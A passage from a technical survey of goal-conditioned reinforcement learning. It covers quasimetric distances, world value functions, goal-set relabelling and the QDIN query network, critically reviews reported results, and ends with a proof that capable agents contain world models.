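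The formula divides each list into $K$ groups, takes the largest positive difference in each group, and averages the results. For example, with one group of two numbers, suppose the start, waypoint and goal have the lists (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, 2). The distance from start to goal is 3, because the first number falls by 3, and the distance back is 2. The distance through the waypoint is 2 + 2 = 4. No choice of numbers can make the detour shorter than the direct distance, because any drop from start to goal must happen over the two legs. Training changes the lists but not the formula, so this guarantee also holds for states that were not in the training data, whereas Zakershahrak's penalty only discourages contradictory answers.

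The guarantee covers only this kind of contradiction, and it does not make the distances correct. A network that put every pair of states at distance 0 would satisfy the triangle inequality. Quasimetric RL (QRL), a method from 2023, adds a training objective that rules this out. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, summarise it as follows:

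$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \ \text{ for every recorded step from } s \text{ to } s'$$

Training pushes all states as far apart as possible while holding each recorded step to a length of at most 1. There are six steps between A3 and the dock, so the triangle inequality limits their distance to 6, and training pushes it up to that limit. In a deterministic environment with enough data, this recovers the true distances. No sequence of recorded steps limits the distance to an unreachable place, so training makes that distance large, which is an advantage over discounted values. However, the method depends on its recordings. If they did not include the move from B1 to C1, training would push the two sides of the floor plan apart, as though the robot could not cross.

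### Consistent distances and failing agents

Consistency between an agent's answers is a poor predictor of whether it reaches its goals. The table combines two sets of results from Opryshko and colleagues for the largest ant maze with stitch data.

| Agent | Triplets that break the triangle inequality | Average size of violation | Success alone | Success with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 1.3% | 588 steps | 1.4% | 78.6% |
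| GCIQL | 5.6% | 575 steps | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| QRL | 0.7% | 0.001 steps | 2.0% | 52.2% |

QRL's violations are so small that they are probably rounding errors, yet its policy almost never crossed the maze. With the same distances and policy, the planner succeeded about half the time, so the distances contained useful information that the policy alone did not use. Good distances cannot make up for a policy that fails over short ranges. In the large humanoid maze, GCIQL's success rate stayed at 0.2% with the planner because its policy was unreliable even when the next goal was close.

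Yamada and colleagues try to improve the distances themselves. They argue that QRL learns only from the individual steps in its recordings and has to guess how distance changes along other possible movements. Their method, ReQRL, estimates how the agent can move over several steps. A car, for example, can't move sideways in one step, but it can in several, by turning, driving forwards, turning back and reversing. ReQRL fits a simple linear model of movement to the recordings and uses it to estimate which displacements $k$ steps can produce. Training then requires the best of these displacements to shorten the predicted distance by exactly the cost of $k$ steps. A second rule, for states near walls, discourages distances that shrink as the agent moves into the wall.

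In a large ant maze where the recordings contain only random exploration, ReQRL succeeded 83% of the time, against 0% for QRL and 9% for a newer quasimetric method. GAS, a method that plans over a graph of states, did better, at 92%. ReQRL touched a wall on only 1% of time steps, compared with 19% for QRL. In a maze with a simulated car, which cannot move sideways, ReQRL beat all the methods it was compared with.

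Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) address very long routes in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They write the value as $e^{-d}$ times its value at the goal, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. They train each distance against a waypoint further along the same recording, so one correction can cover many steps. In the largest humanoid maze with stitch data, this method succeeded 26.5% of the time, while training only on single steps gave 0%. They also built a bigger ant maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross, and only their method ever succeeded in it among those they tested. On a real robot arm, the trained policy could place up to four objects in sequence, although no recording showed more than one such task.

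These headline results measure whether agents reach goals, how much of a task they complete, or how often they hit walls, all of which depend on the policy as well as the distances. Testing a distance as an answer to a question means comparing it with the length of the shortest route. This is easy on a small grid, where a program can search every route, but much harder for a humanoid robot.

### World value functions

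*World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) describes an agent that learns about every other goal while it learns an ordinary task. The agent builds its own set of goals from the states where it has experienced the end of an episode. The test environment is Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms. The agent can choose to stop on any square, so every square can become one of its goals. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and stopping gives a reward of 10 if the square is a goal of the current task.

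The agent also changes its own reward. It receives a large penalty $\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}}$ if it ends the episode anywhere other than the goal $g$ it is aiming for, and the normal reward otherwise. Without the penalty, it would head for whichever square gave the highest reward and learn nothing about the others. After each move, ordinary Q-learning updates the estimate $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$ for every goal found so far, so the agent learns about all of them from a single episode.

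For deterministic environments, the researchers prove that the optimal world value function contains a best policy for reaching every reachable goal. Taking the highest value over all goals gives the ordinary value function for the current task. In Four Rooms, an agent learning a world value function learned its task from less experience than an ordinary Q-learner, even though it had more to learn. The researchers suggest that aiming for different goals made it explore better.

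There is no discounting here, so a square's value for goal $g$ is lower than the value at $g$ by 0.1 for every move between them. An error of 0.01 in the value shifts the inferred distance by a tenth of a move, however far away the goal is. The logarithm no longer magnifies errors, but the errors themselves may still be larger for distant goals because each square's estimate builds on the estimate for the next square.

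The same values also reveal what actions do. If every state is a goal, there is one Bellman equation per goal for each state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\bar{Q}^*(s,g,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s')\,\big[\bar{R}(s,g,a,s') + \bar{V}^*(s',g)\big]$$

We know the values and rewards, but not the probabilities $p(s,a,s')$ of ending up in each state. There are as many equations as unknowns, so we can solve for the probabilities.

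This is like finding a position from its distances to several landmarks. Suppose we want to know where the robot ends up if it moves east from B1. The values show that after the move it is 2 steps from the dock and 1 step from the charging point. Both C1 and D2 are at those distances. The value for a third goal, A3, shows that the robot is 4 steps from A3 after the move, which matches C1 but not D2.

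Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on the four moves from the centre of each room, drawing an arrow in the most likely next square for each move. When they used the equations for all states and goals, some arrows were in the wrong squares. The learned values were not close enough to optimal for some combinations of state and goal, and errors in the values for faraway goals affected the predictions of the next square. They corrected this by restricting both the possible next states and the goals to the squares around the agent. The correction relies on knowing in advance that a move leads only to a nearby square, and that knowledge didn't come from the value function.

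They then trained the agent on transitions inferred from its own values. This was harmful early in training, when the values were still wrong. When they used only inferred transitions that satisfied the Bellman equations to within a mean squared error of $10^{-5}$, the agent needed less experience to learn. The whole test used a small deterministic grid, and the researchers leave stochastic and more complex environments to future work. Richens and colleagues' proof is about extracting the same kind of knowledge from an agent's choices instead of its values.

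### Combining goals with AND, OR and NOT

Once an agent has a world value function, it can take on a new task without learning new routes. The penalty for travelling to each square stays the same, and only the reward for stopping there changes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced the final rewards in a function learned for one task in Four Rooms and got optimal policies for two other tasks, each an OR over many squares: reaching any hallway and reaching the bottom of the grid.

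The separation between travel costs and final rewards allows other logical combinations too, an idea that the same researchers developed in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Suppose the warehouse robot pays 0.1 per move and earns 10 for stopping on a wanted square and 0 for stopping elsewhere. One task is to stop in column C and another is to stop in row 3. For each goal square:

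- OR takes the higher of the two tasks' values, so a square counts if either task wants it.
- AND takes the lower, so a square counts only if both tasks want it.
- NOT adds the value from a task that wants every square to the value from a task that wants none, then subtracts the value from the original task. The travel cost stays in place and the final reward flips.

For AND, the dock at C3 is the only square that satisfies both tasks. It is six moves from A3, so the combined task is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 from there. Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information to calculate this. From A3, the column task is worth 9.6, because C1 is four moves away, and the row task is worth 10, because the robot is already in row 3. The lower value, 9.6, is too high because the two values refer to different squares, and neither shows how far the robot must go to satisfy both tasks at once.

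These combinations describe only where the robot stops. They can't express "reach the dock without crossing C2", which needs a value function that tracks safety along the route.

### Asking about sets of goals

In most robot tasks, only part of the final state matters. A worker who wants a box on a shelf doesn't care where the robot's elbow ends up. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that hindsight relabelling usually treats the complete later state as the goal, so the agent learns that it has failed unless every joint position and speed matches.

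The GS-HER method adds a query to the goal. The query is a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each variable that has to match. If only cube position is set to 1, the goal is the set of all states in which the cube is in the right place. A recorded state is evidence that the agent can reach every set containing it, so one recording can train the agent on many queries. The program picks queries at random during training. Afterwards, a user can change the query without retraining the agent.

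The researchers added this to five learning methods and tested them on five OGBench object-handling tasks. Average success was 24.5% with complete states as goals and 55.0% with the change. Agents trained only on the variables used for scoring reached 60.6%, but they can answer only that one query. In point mazes, where almost nothing is irrelevant, the change made no difference on average. Training on many queries can also reduce success. In the ant maze, two of the five methods fell from 82% to 54% and from 61% to 30%.

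The researchers switched one trained agent between queries about the cube's position, its rotation and the position of the robot's hand. The agent handled these well but struggled when a query required the cube's position and orientation together. An agent therefore may not have learned to satisfy every query that can be stated.

They also looked at distance estimates during one successful attempt to move a cube. With complete states as goals, the estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube reached its target. With the query for cube position, it fell as the cube approached the target, closely following the estimate of an agent trained only on that goal. This example is encouraging, but it compares the estimate with another agent's estimate rather than with the number of steps remaining.

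Switching on several variables is a form of AND. The list cannot express OR or NOT, but a user can get OR by asking two questions and taking the shorter distance, because the distance to a set of states is the distance to its nearest member. The same method fails for AND, for the reason the column and row tasks showed.

### When actions have uncertain results

In a deterministic environment, one number describes the distance to a goal, but when actions can fail, there are several ways to measure it. If the robot's wheels slip, as in the earlier example of driving east, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8, the shortest possible trip from A3 to the dock still takes 6 steps, but the average trip takes 7.5. The probability of arriving within six steps is $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$, although the robot will almost certainly arrive eventually.

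The discounted value is now the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the arrival time and a trip that never arrives counts as 0, so it measures none of these directly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the dock's value is about 0.458, which converts to 7.4 steps. The rule for reachable sets therefore excludes the dock at six and seven steps and includes it at eight, even though one trip in five takes more than eight.

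The answers differ more when a failure can be permanent. Suppose the robot can reach a second charging point by an aisle that takes 20 steps and always works, or by a shortcut that takes 5 steps but leaves it stuck for good one time in five. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the aisle is worth 0.818 and the shortcut 0.761. The shortcut's value converts to 27 steps, although no trip by either route takes 27 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in the same environment, the shortcut converts to 7 steps and becomes the better choice. The discount factor determines how many steps saved offset a 20% risk of failure.

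QRL's objective also fails when outcomes are uncertain, because it treats a lucky outcome as something the robot can choose. Suppose a machine sends the robot to a square beside the goal one time in ten and otherwise into a sealed room. If the recordings include one lucky trip, QRL limits the length of that trip to 1, and the goal appears to be two steps away.

Myers and colleagues address this by averaging over outcomes. They use the successor distance, which for the best policy is

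$$d\big((s,a),g\big) = \log V^*_g(g) - \log Q^*_g(s,a)$$

Here the Q-function adds up the discounted probabilities of being at the goal at each future time. The distance grows when the goal is further away or the agent is less likely to reach it. In training, $e^{-d}$ for an action has to equal $\gamma$ times the average of $e^{-d}$ over the possible next states. For the machine, with $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a distance equivalent to about 231 steps instead of 2. The successor distance still obeys the triangle inequality, so the network can keep its quasimetric design. The researchers prove that their procedure converges to the optimal distance if the recordings cover every state and action.

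Their tests use OGBench mazes with random teleporters. In a point maze with stitch data, their method reached 29.3%, compared with 8.6% for QRL. But simple imitation of the recordings reached 31.5%, and GCIVL, which learns an ordinary value function with no quasimetric structure, reached 44.4%. In an ant maze with exploratory data, their method reached 49.6%, compared with 32.0% for GCIVL and 2.3% for QRL. Averaging over outcomes clearly fixes much of what goes wrong with QRL, but it is less clear that a quasimetric is the best choice when outcomes are random.

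Even a perfect successor distance combines delay and risk in a single number, so it doesn't show whether a goal is far away or just hard to reach. Distinguishing the two requires training separate predictions. One general value function can estimate the probability of arrival, with an outcome of 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the robot gets stuck. Another can estimate the time to arrival, with a cumulant of 1 per step, but the expected time is infinite if there is any chance of getting stuck for good. The choice of policy also matters, because the robot is most likely to reach the second charging point by the aisle but might get there soonest by the shortcut.

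## Networks with a separate module for each kind of question

World value functions provide distances and predictions about actions as by-products of learning to reach goals. Zakershahrak instead trains a network on the questions themselves. The Query-Conditioned Deterministic Inference Network (QDIN) takes a state and a question as inputs. It has four query heads, parts of the network that each learn to answer one kind of query. The heads output reachable sets, paths, comparisons and actions.

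### From question to answer

The state encoder turns the map into numerical features. It has three convolutional layers, which produce 32, 64 and 128 features per square. Each layer computes new features for every square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the map. The query encoder turns the question into 80 numbers. Sixteen represent the type of question, and the other 64 represent its details, such as the target square or the step limit $H$.

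Cross-attention combines the two. It compares the query's numbers with the features of each square, gives each square a weight according to how well they match, and averages the squares' features using those weights. The network adds the result to the original features:

$$h_{\text{fused}} = \text{CrossAttention}(h_q, h_s, h_s) + h_s$$

Here $h_q$ is the encoded query and $h_s$ the encoded state. If someone asks about the loading dock from A3, training might lead the network to put a large weight on B1, the only way out of column A. The combined features then go to the head for that type of query:

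- The reachability head outputs a probability for every square on the map. It also receives the first layer's features directly, so that it keeps fine detail about where the walls are.
- The path head is a recurrent network that builds a route one waypoint at a time. It also outputs a distance.
- The comparison head outputs the probability that one goal ranks above another.
- The policy head outputs a probability for each action.

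The query families also include values, but the preprint describes no head for them. The formula for the comparison head has a more serious problem:

$$\hat{p}(g_1 \succ g_2) = \sigma\big(\text{MLP}(|f(g_1) - f(g_2)|)\big)$$

MLP is a small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to between 0 and 1. The absolute difference between two goals is the same in either order, so if the head gives a probability of 0.9 that the charging point is nearer than the dock, it must also give 0.9 that the dock is nearer than the charging point. On a test with every pair in both orders, it would score exactly 50%. Zakershahrak reports up to 92%, so either the code differs from the printed formula or the order of the goals within the test pairs revealed some of the answers.

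### Training on computed answers

All the parts train together on one combined loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_{\text{control}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \sum_{q} \alpha_q \frac{\mathcal{L}_q}{\text{EMA}[\mathcal{L}_q]} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first term is the temporal-difference error, which trains the agent to collect reward. The second adds up the errors on each type of query, each divided by its own running average (EMA). For example, a path loss of 8 with a running average of 10 counts as 0.8, and so does a reachability loss of 0.02 with a running average of 0.025. Without this division, errors measured in steps would outweigh errors measured in probabilities. The third term penalizes contradictions between reachable sets and distances. The weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term matters.

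No term ties the answers to the policy, so nothing in the loss makes the answers faithful.

Training follows a curriculum that starts mostly with point queries and moves on to sets and then paths, because Zakershahrak expects features learned from simple queries to help with harder ones. The training program picks a query, computes the correct answer from the true transition function, and adds both to the training data. Horde's robots, by contrast, learned from their own sensor readings. The computed answers contain no errors, but anyone who has the true transition function can already answer the same questions with a search.

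The network could still be worth having if it were faster. Zakershahrak reports that it answers most queries in under 10 milliseconds, while classical planners need 100 to 1,000 times more computation. However, a 32-by-32 grid has only 1,024 squares, so a simple search that visits each square once and tries four moves from it makes at most 4,096 checks. That should take an ordinary computer a few milliseconds at most. The reported gap is probably due more to how the planners were set up than to search in general. Speed would be a stronger argument for the network in a much larger environment, where search is slow.

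### Confidence and abstention

After training, Zakershahrak adjusts each head's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the head's raw output $z$ by a number $T^*$ before converting it into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(z / T^*)$$

A raw output of 3 normally gives a probability of 0.95, but with $T^* = 2$ it gives 0.82. $T^*$ is the value that makes the probabilities best fit a separate set of examples. Because the same $T^*$ applies to every answer from a head, scaling can correct a head that is consistently overconfident, but not one that is overconfident about some parts of the map and underconfident about others. Scaling also never changes a "yes" to a "no".

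Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. The usual method sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. It finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

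Suppose a network gets 54 of 60 answers right in a bin where its average confidence is 0.95, and 30 of 40 right in a bin where its average confidence is 0.70. It is overconfident by 0.05 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.05 in the second, so its ECE is 0.05. QDIN's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.

That is a small error, but a low ECE does not make answers useful. If half the squares people ask about are reachable, a program that always answers "yes, with 50% confidence" has an ECE of 0. The preprint also doesn't define its version of ECE, and the number of bins can affect the result.

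The network can also abstain when its highest probability is below a threshold $\tau$. With a suitable threshold, QDIN answered 80% of queries and got 95% of those right. The rule is clear for a yes-or-no question, but a reachable set has a probability for every square. The robot's own square is always reachable, so the highest probability on the map should be close to 1 even if the network's predictions for the other squares are uncertain. The formula doesn't account for this, or for distances, which aren't probabilities.

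### Results on small grids

Zakershahrak tested QDIN on deterministic grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 squares, with obstacles and few rewards. The score for reachable sets is intersection over union (IoU), the number of squares in both the predicted and the true set divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R} \cup R|}$$

On the floor plan, the robot can reach five squares from A3 within four steps. A network that lists those five and wrongly adds D1 scores 5/6, or 0.83. All wrong squares count equally. A program that simply lists every open square can also score well. Nine of the ten open squares are within six steps of A3, so the program would score 0.9 on that question. The preprint's baselines do not include such a program.

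The main experiment compared three ways of training the network. Control-only training used reward, query-only training used questions, and mixed training used both.

| Training | Reachability (IoU) | Average distance error | Comparisons correct | Actions correct | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-only | 0.72 | 8.4 steps | 74% | 81% | 0.89 |
| Query-only | 0.99 | 1.2 steps | 92% | 43% | 0.31 |
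| Mixed | 0.97 | 2.1 steps | 88% | 76% | 0.82 |

Mixed training lowered return by 0.07 but made answers much better. Query-only training did better than mixed training on all three measures of answer quality, although Zakershahrak describes mixed training as consistently better at answering than either alternative.

The control-only row is hard to interpret because the preprint does not explain how the query heads could answer questions without query training. If the heads were trained afterwards on a fixed encoder, the 0.72 indicates how much the encoder learned about reachability while training to collect reward. If the heads were never trained, the score indicates almost nothing about the encoder.

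In an ablation study, which removes one component at a time to see how much it contributes, the specialised heads mattered most:

| Component removed | Change in reachability | Change in distance error | Change in comparisons | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised heads | −0.18 | +5.1 steps | −15 points | −0.04 |
| Cross-attention | −0.12 | +3.4 steps | −8 points | −0.02 |
| Layered state encoder | −0.07 | +2.2 steps | −5 points | −0.01 |
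| Curriculum | −0.05 | +1.3 steps | −4 points | −0.01 |
| Consistency penalty | −0.03 | +0.8 steps | −2 points | +0.01 |

Zakershahrak takes this as evidence that each kind of question needs its own kind of module. But the specialised heads also add about 40% to the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so some of the loss may come from the network being smaller without the heads. A fairer test would replace the specialised heads with plain ones of the same size.

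Another test used composite queries, which combine familiar queries in ways the network had not seen in training. These included unions and intersections of reachable sets, routes through a given waypoint, and comparisons with extra conditions. QDIN answered 73% correctly, compared with 41% for a baseline with a shared network and simple heads. Suppose one robot starts at A3 with four moves and another starts at the dock with two. They can meet only at C1, the one square in both reachable sets. If a network gives both sets correctly, a few lines of ordinary code can find their intersection without error. It might therefore be better to have the network answer the simple questions and a program combine the answers.

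Training on set and path queries together improved performance on both, but training on all query types in equal amounts could make them interfere with one another.

### Two missing comparisons

The abstract claims that specialised networks do better than both unified models and methods that extract answers after training. Two baselines named in the experiments would test this claim more fully. One uses an independent network for each type of query, and the other is a standard agent trained for control that answers queries by searching at test time. The preprint's text and tables give no numbers for either.

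If independent networks answer as well as QDIN, there is little reason to build a single agent around all the questions, except to save memory. If the search baseline can use the true transition function, its answers about reachability and distance are exact, so QDIN could beat it only on speed. If it searches a learned model instead, QDIN might also be more accurate. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiments or a follow-up.

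### Knowledge without control

Zakershahrak claims that the representations (the features that the encoder passes to the heads) best suited to answering questions "differ fundamentally" from those best suited to control. The evidence is that training only on queries gave an IoU of 0.99 but a return of only 0.31.

This result is partly built into the experiment, because query-only training included no learning from reward and so couldn't teach the agent which square gives a reward. On the floor plan, a robot could know every distance exactly and still have no reason to prefer the dock to the charging point. The policy head may also have been untrained. The preprint lists "which action?" among the point queries, but doesn't specify whether query-only training included it. If it did, choosing the correct action only 43% of the time is a real failure; otherwise, the low score is expected.

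An agent with exact distances, a known goal and a one-step model of its moves wouldn't need a policy head. It could simply move to the neighbouring square nearest the goal:

$$\pi(s,g) = \arg\min_a\ d(T(s,a),\, g)$$

At C1, for instance, the robot can go south to C2, one step from the dock, or east to D1 or west to B1, each three steps away. It goes south, and repeating the rule takes it to the dock by a shortest route.

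QDIN's distances aren't exact, though, and this rule is sensitive to small errors. The square reached by moving towards the goal is only two steps closer to it than the square reached by moving away, while the average error after query-only training was 1.2 steps. If the network gave 2.4 for C2 and 1.9 for D1, the robot would turn east, even though neither estimate is unusually bad. The rule would still work if the errors for neighbouring squares tended to go in the same direction, as they may well do. Someone would have to check how often the network ranks neighbouring squares correctly, because the average error doesn't show this.

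The mixed result is also evidence against a fundamental conflict between the two objectives. One shared encoder supported both an IoU of 0.97 and a return of 0.82, most of what each kind of training achieved alone. The remaining difference could come from limited capacity or from how the loss weights the objectives.

There is also a theoretical argument that distances contain enough information for control. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by a list of its temporal distances from all other states. For the dock, the list would give 6 for A3, 5 for A2, 1 for C2 and so on. They prove that some policy that receives only the current state and this list can reach every goal optimally. The theorem does not show that such a policy is easy to learn. It also covers only the representation of the goal, since the policy still receives the full state.

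Park and colleagues train a value function and give its internal description of the goal to a separate policy. They report consistent improvements across 20 OGBench tasks. This suggests that knowledge about distance helps control, but a later experiment casts doubt on this explanation.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, gave agents the exact distances from up to 256 landmarks to the goal, computed by searching the maze. They compared these with the learned version from Park and colleagues in nine combinations of maze and learning method. Agents given the exact distances did better in two combinations and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other six.

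They then replaced the distances with random numbers that identified the goal's location but contained no information about distance. In a large ant maze, the agent GCIVL succeeded 31.9% of the time with random numbers, 30.0% with exact distances, 32.2% with learned distances and 15.7% with the goal's raw coordinates. Learned distances therefore helped in this maze compared with raw coordinates, but random numbers helped about as much.

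Attaching the same random numbers to the agent's own position instead of the goal raised success by about 40 points. Exact distances also helped there, but random numbers did at least as well. Sakib and colleagues suggest that exact distances change too little from one location to the next, so the network has trouble telling neighbouring positions apart. This fits the problem with QDIN's distances, where a small error can reverse the ranking of two nearby squares. They say they have not established the mechanism. The benefit did not carry over to object-handling tasks or simple point mazes.

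These findings support the claim that an agent can have accurate knowledge and fail to use it, which is a weaker version of Zakershahrak's claim. They don't show that knowledge and control need incompatible representations.

### What policies and value functions each need

Actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic), provide better evidence for a real difference. The two often share an encoder. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the critic's errors dominate training, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. If the actor dominates, the value estimates may become less accurate.

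Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the video game Ninja. The opening screens of two levels differ only in colours and background patterns, and the best move in both is to go right. But a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other, so their starting values differ. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.99, these values would be about 7.9 and 6.1. The screen doesn't show how long the level is, so a network can predict the value accurately only by memorising something else, such as the background colour. A policy that shares those features may then respond to the background too and fail on new levels.

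The researchers tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels. As agents trained on more levels, from 200 up to 10,000, their scores on new levels rose but their value predictions became less accurate. The researchers then built an agent with a separate network for values. Its policy network learned to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and it depends less on how much of the level remains than the value does. With a standard agent's score set at 100, their best version scored 163.7 on new levels, compared with 152.2 for the strongest rival, but the rival did better on the training levels, at 144.5 against 132.2.

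Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic networks encode when they are separate. The table shows how the information they encode changes compared with a shared encoder, for a standard agent on Procgen.

| Information | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
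| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

The last row is the most relevant to queries, because questions about reachability and distance depend on which states follow which, and the actor's features lost almost all of this information. An agent trained only to act might therefore discard information that a query head needs, which is the pattern Zakershahrak describes.

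An example from Garcin and colleagues shows why. A robot inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest representation that supports perfect decisions has two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The smallest that supports perfect value predictions has one code for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. These codes don't indicate whether the current part is defective, so a policy that receives only them can do no better than reject every part.

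The conflict in this example comes from requiring the smallest possible representation. A slightly larger one could store both the state of the current part and the number left. In practice, separate networks did use parameters more efficiently, outperforming a shared network with four times as many. But Garcin and colleagues also found that teaching the actor about values could help when the training data was large and varied enough. Predicting how the environment changes also improved two of the three learning methods they tested. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which completely separate networks made no progress on many games because the policy had relied on value learning to develop useful features.

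Learning to answer questions can therefore help or hurt a policy, depending on the questions and the data. Neither study tested reachability or distance queries. Procgen also hides part of the state and changes the level between episodes. A small, fully visible map, by contrast, contains everything needed to calculate the distance to a known goal and the best move.

### A test that could settle the question

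A direct test would freeze the weights of a QDIN encoder trained only on queries, then train a new policy head on top of it with reward. If the return rose to about 0.89, the level that control-only training reached, the query-trained features must have contained what the policy needed, and the original return of 0.31 reflected a lack of reward training. If the return stayed near 0.31 despite plenty of reward training, the claim about representations would be much stronger.

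The test needs two comparisons. The first trains the same policy head on a frozen control-trained encoder, to show how well a head of that size can do with suitable features. The second trains it on a frozen encoder with random weights, because a large enough head might learn a good policy from almost any features that preserve the map. All three heads should get the same amount of experience. The researchers would also have to train the 16 numbers that represent the "which action?" query, since the encoder might never have encountered it.

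The reverse test would be to train new query heads on a frozen encoder that was trained for control. The reported IoU of 0.72 may already come from such a test, but this is unclear from the preprint. Sakib and colleagues come closest to the forward test, but they change the information that goes into a policy and do not reuse an encoder trained on queries.

### Beyond the grid

QDIN's results come from one kind of small, deterministic environment in which a program can compute every answer. Zakershahrak suggests replacing single answers with probability distributions when actions have uncertain results, but does not test this. Zakershahrak also leaves continuous environments, such as a robot arm's range of positions, to future work. The preprint includes no formal verification or user study.

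To address some of these gaps, Zakershahrak calls for benchmarks that score an agent's knowledge as well as its reward, systematic ways to match modules to types of question, and a theory of the trade-off between answering and acting. The four query families would need to expand to cover questions about causes and the order of events, such as "Can you reach the dock without crossing C2 first?" Training on many types of query also takes more varied data than ordinary reinforcement learning. Zakershahrak proposes reducing the amount of data needed by training on the most informative queries, though outside a simulator someone would still have to find the correct answers.

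## Recovering an agent's knowledge from its choices

Training QDIN requires the correct answers in advance, and nothing ties the network's answers to the agent's actions. Richens and colleagues avoid both problems in *General agents contain world models* by giving an agent goals and inferring the transition function from the actions it picks. Their proof covers any sufficiently capable agent, regardless of how it was built or trained. An observer can then search the recovered function for answers to other queries.

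### Goals made of several steps

The proof needs goals more complicated than "go to the dock". Richens and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They use three of its time expressions: "now" ($\top$) for the current step, "next" ($\bigcirc$) for the step after it, and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) for any time from now on. A basic goal combines one of these with a set of wanted states or actions, so $\Diamond[S = C3]$ means "reach the dock eventually". A sequential goal puts basic goals in a fixed order. A composite goal joins several sequential goals with OR, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

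Their example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine, through a fixed series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, looking for an engineer is the better plan, and if engineers are hard to find, the robot should attempt the repair. To choose well, the robot must somehow account for how likely each plan is to succeed, so its choice contains information about those probabilities.

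### How good the agent has to be

The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent has to achieve it at least 48% of the time. A perfect agent has a $\delta$ of 0.

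The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and never choose actions at random. Requiring every state to be reachable from every other excludes some of the cases that matter most to a safety engineer, such as a one-way gate or a shortcut that can leave the robot stuck for good. On the floor plan, the robot must also be able to leave the dock, so entering it can no longer end the task.

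Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true probability of 0.7.

| Goal depth | Perfect agent | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
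| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 21. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to handle long and varied goals must have learned a world model, even if it is nominally model-free. The proof requires competence only at a family of about $n$ goals.

### Reading a probability from a first move

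Suppose someone wants to find out how often the robot succeeds when it drives east from B1. The true probability is 0.7, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays at B1. The questioner sets a goal that involves ten tries at this move and can be achieved in two ways. The robot can first drive west, in which case exactly $r$ of the ten tries must succeed, or first drive south, in which case exactly $r+1$ must succeed. At A3, both moves run into the edge of the floor, so the first move only indicates which alternative the robot is attempting.

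In temporal logic, one of the sequences that begin by driving west looks like this:

$$\big\langle\, [A = \text{west}],\ \Diamond[S = B1, A = \text{east}],\ \bigcirc[S = C1],\ \Diamond[S = B1, A = \text{east}],\ \bigcirc[S \ne C1],\ \dots \big\rangle$$

Here the first try succeeds and the second fails. The full goal combines every sequence of successes and failures that gives the right total. Each try uses two basic goals and the declaration uses one, so a goal with ten tries has depth 21.

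After declaring, the robot can't improve its odds. It has to return to B1 and drive east ten times, and the floor determines how many tries succeed. A perfect robot therefore declares whichever total is more likely.

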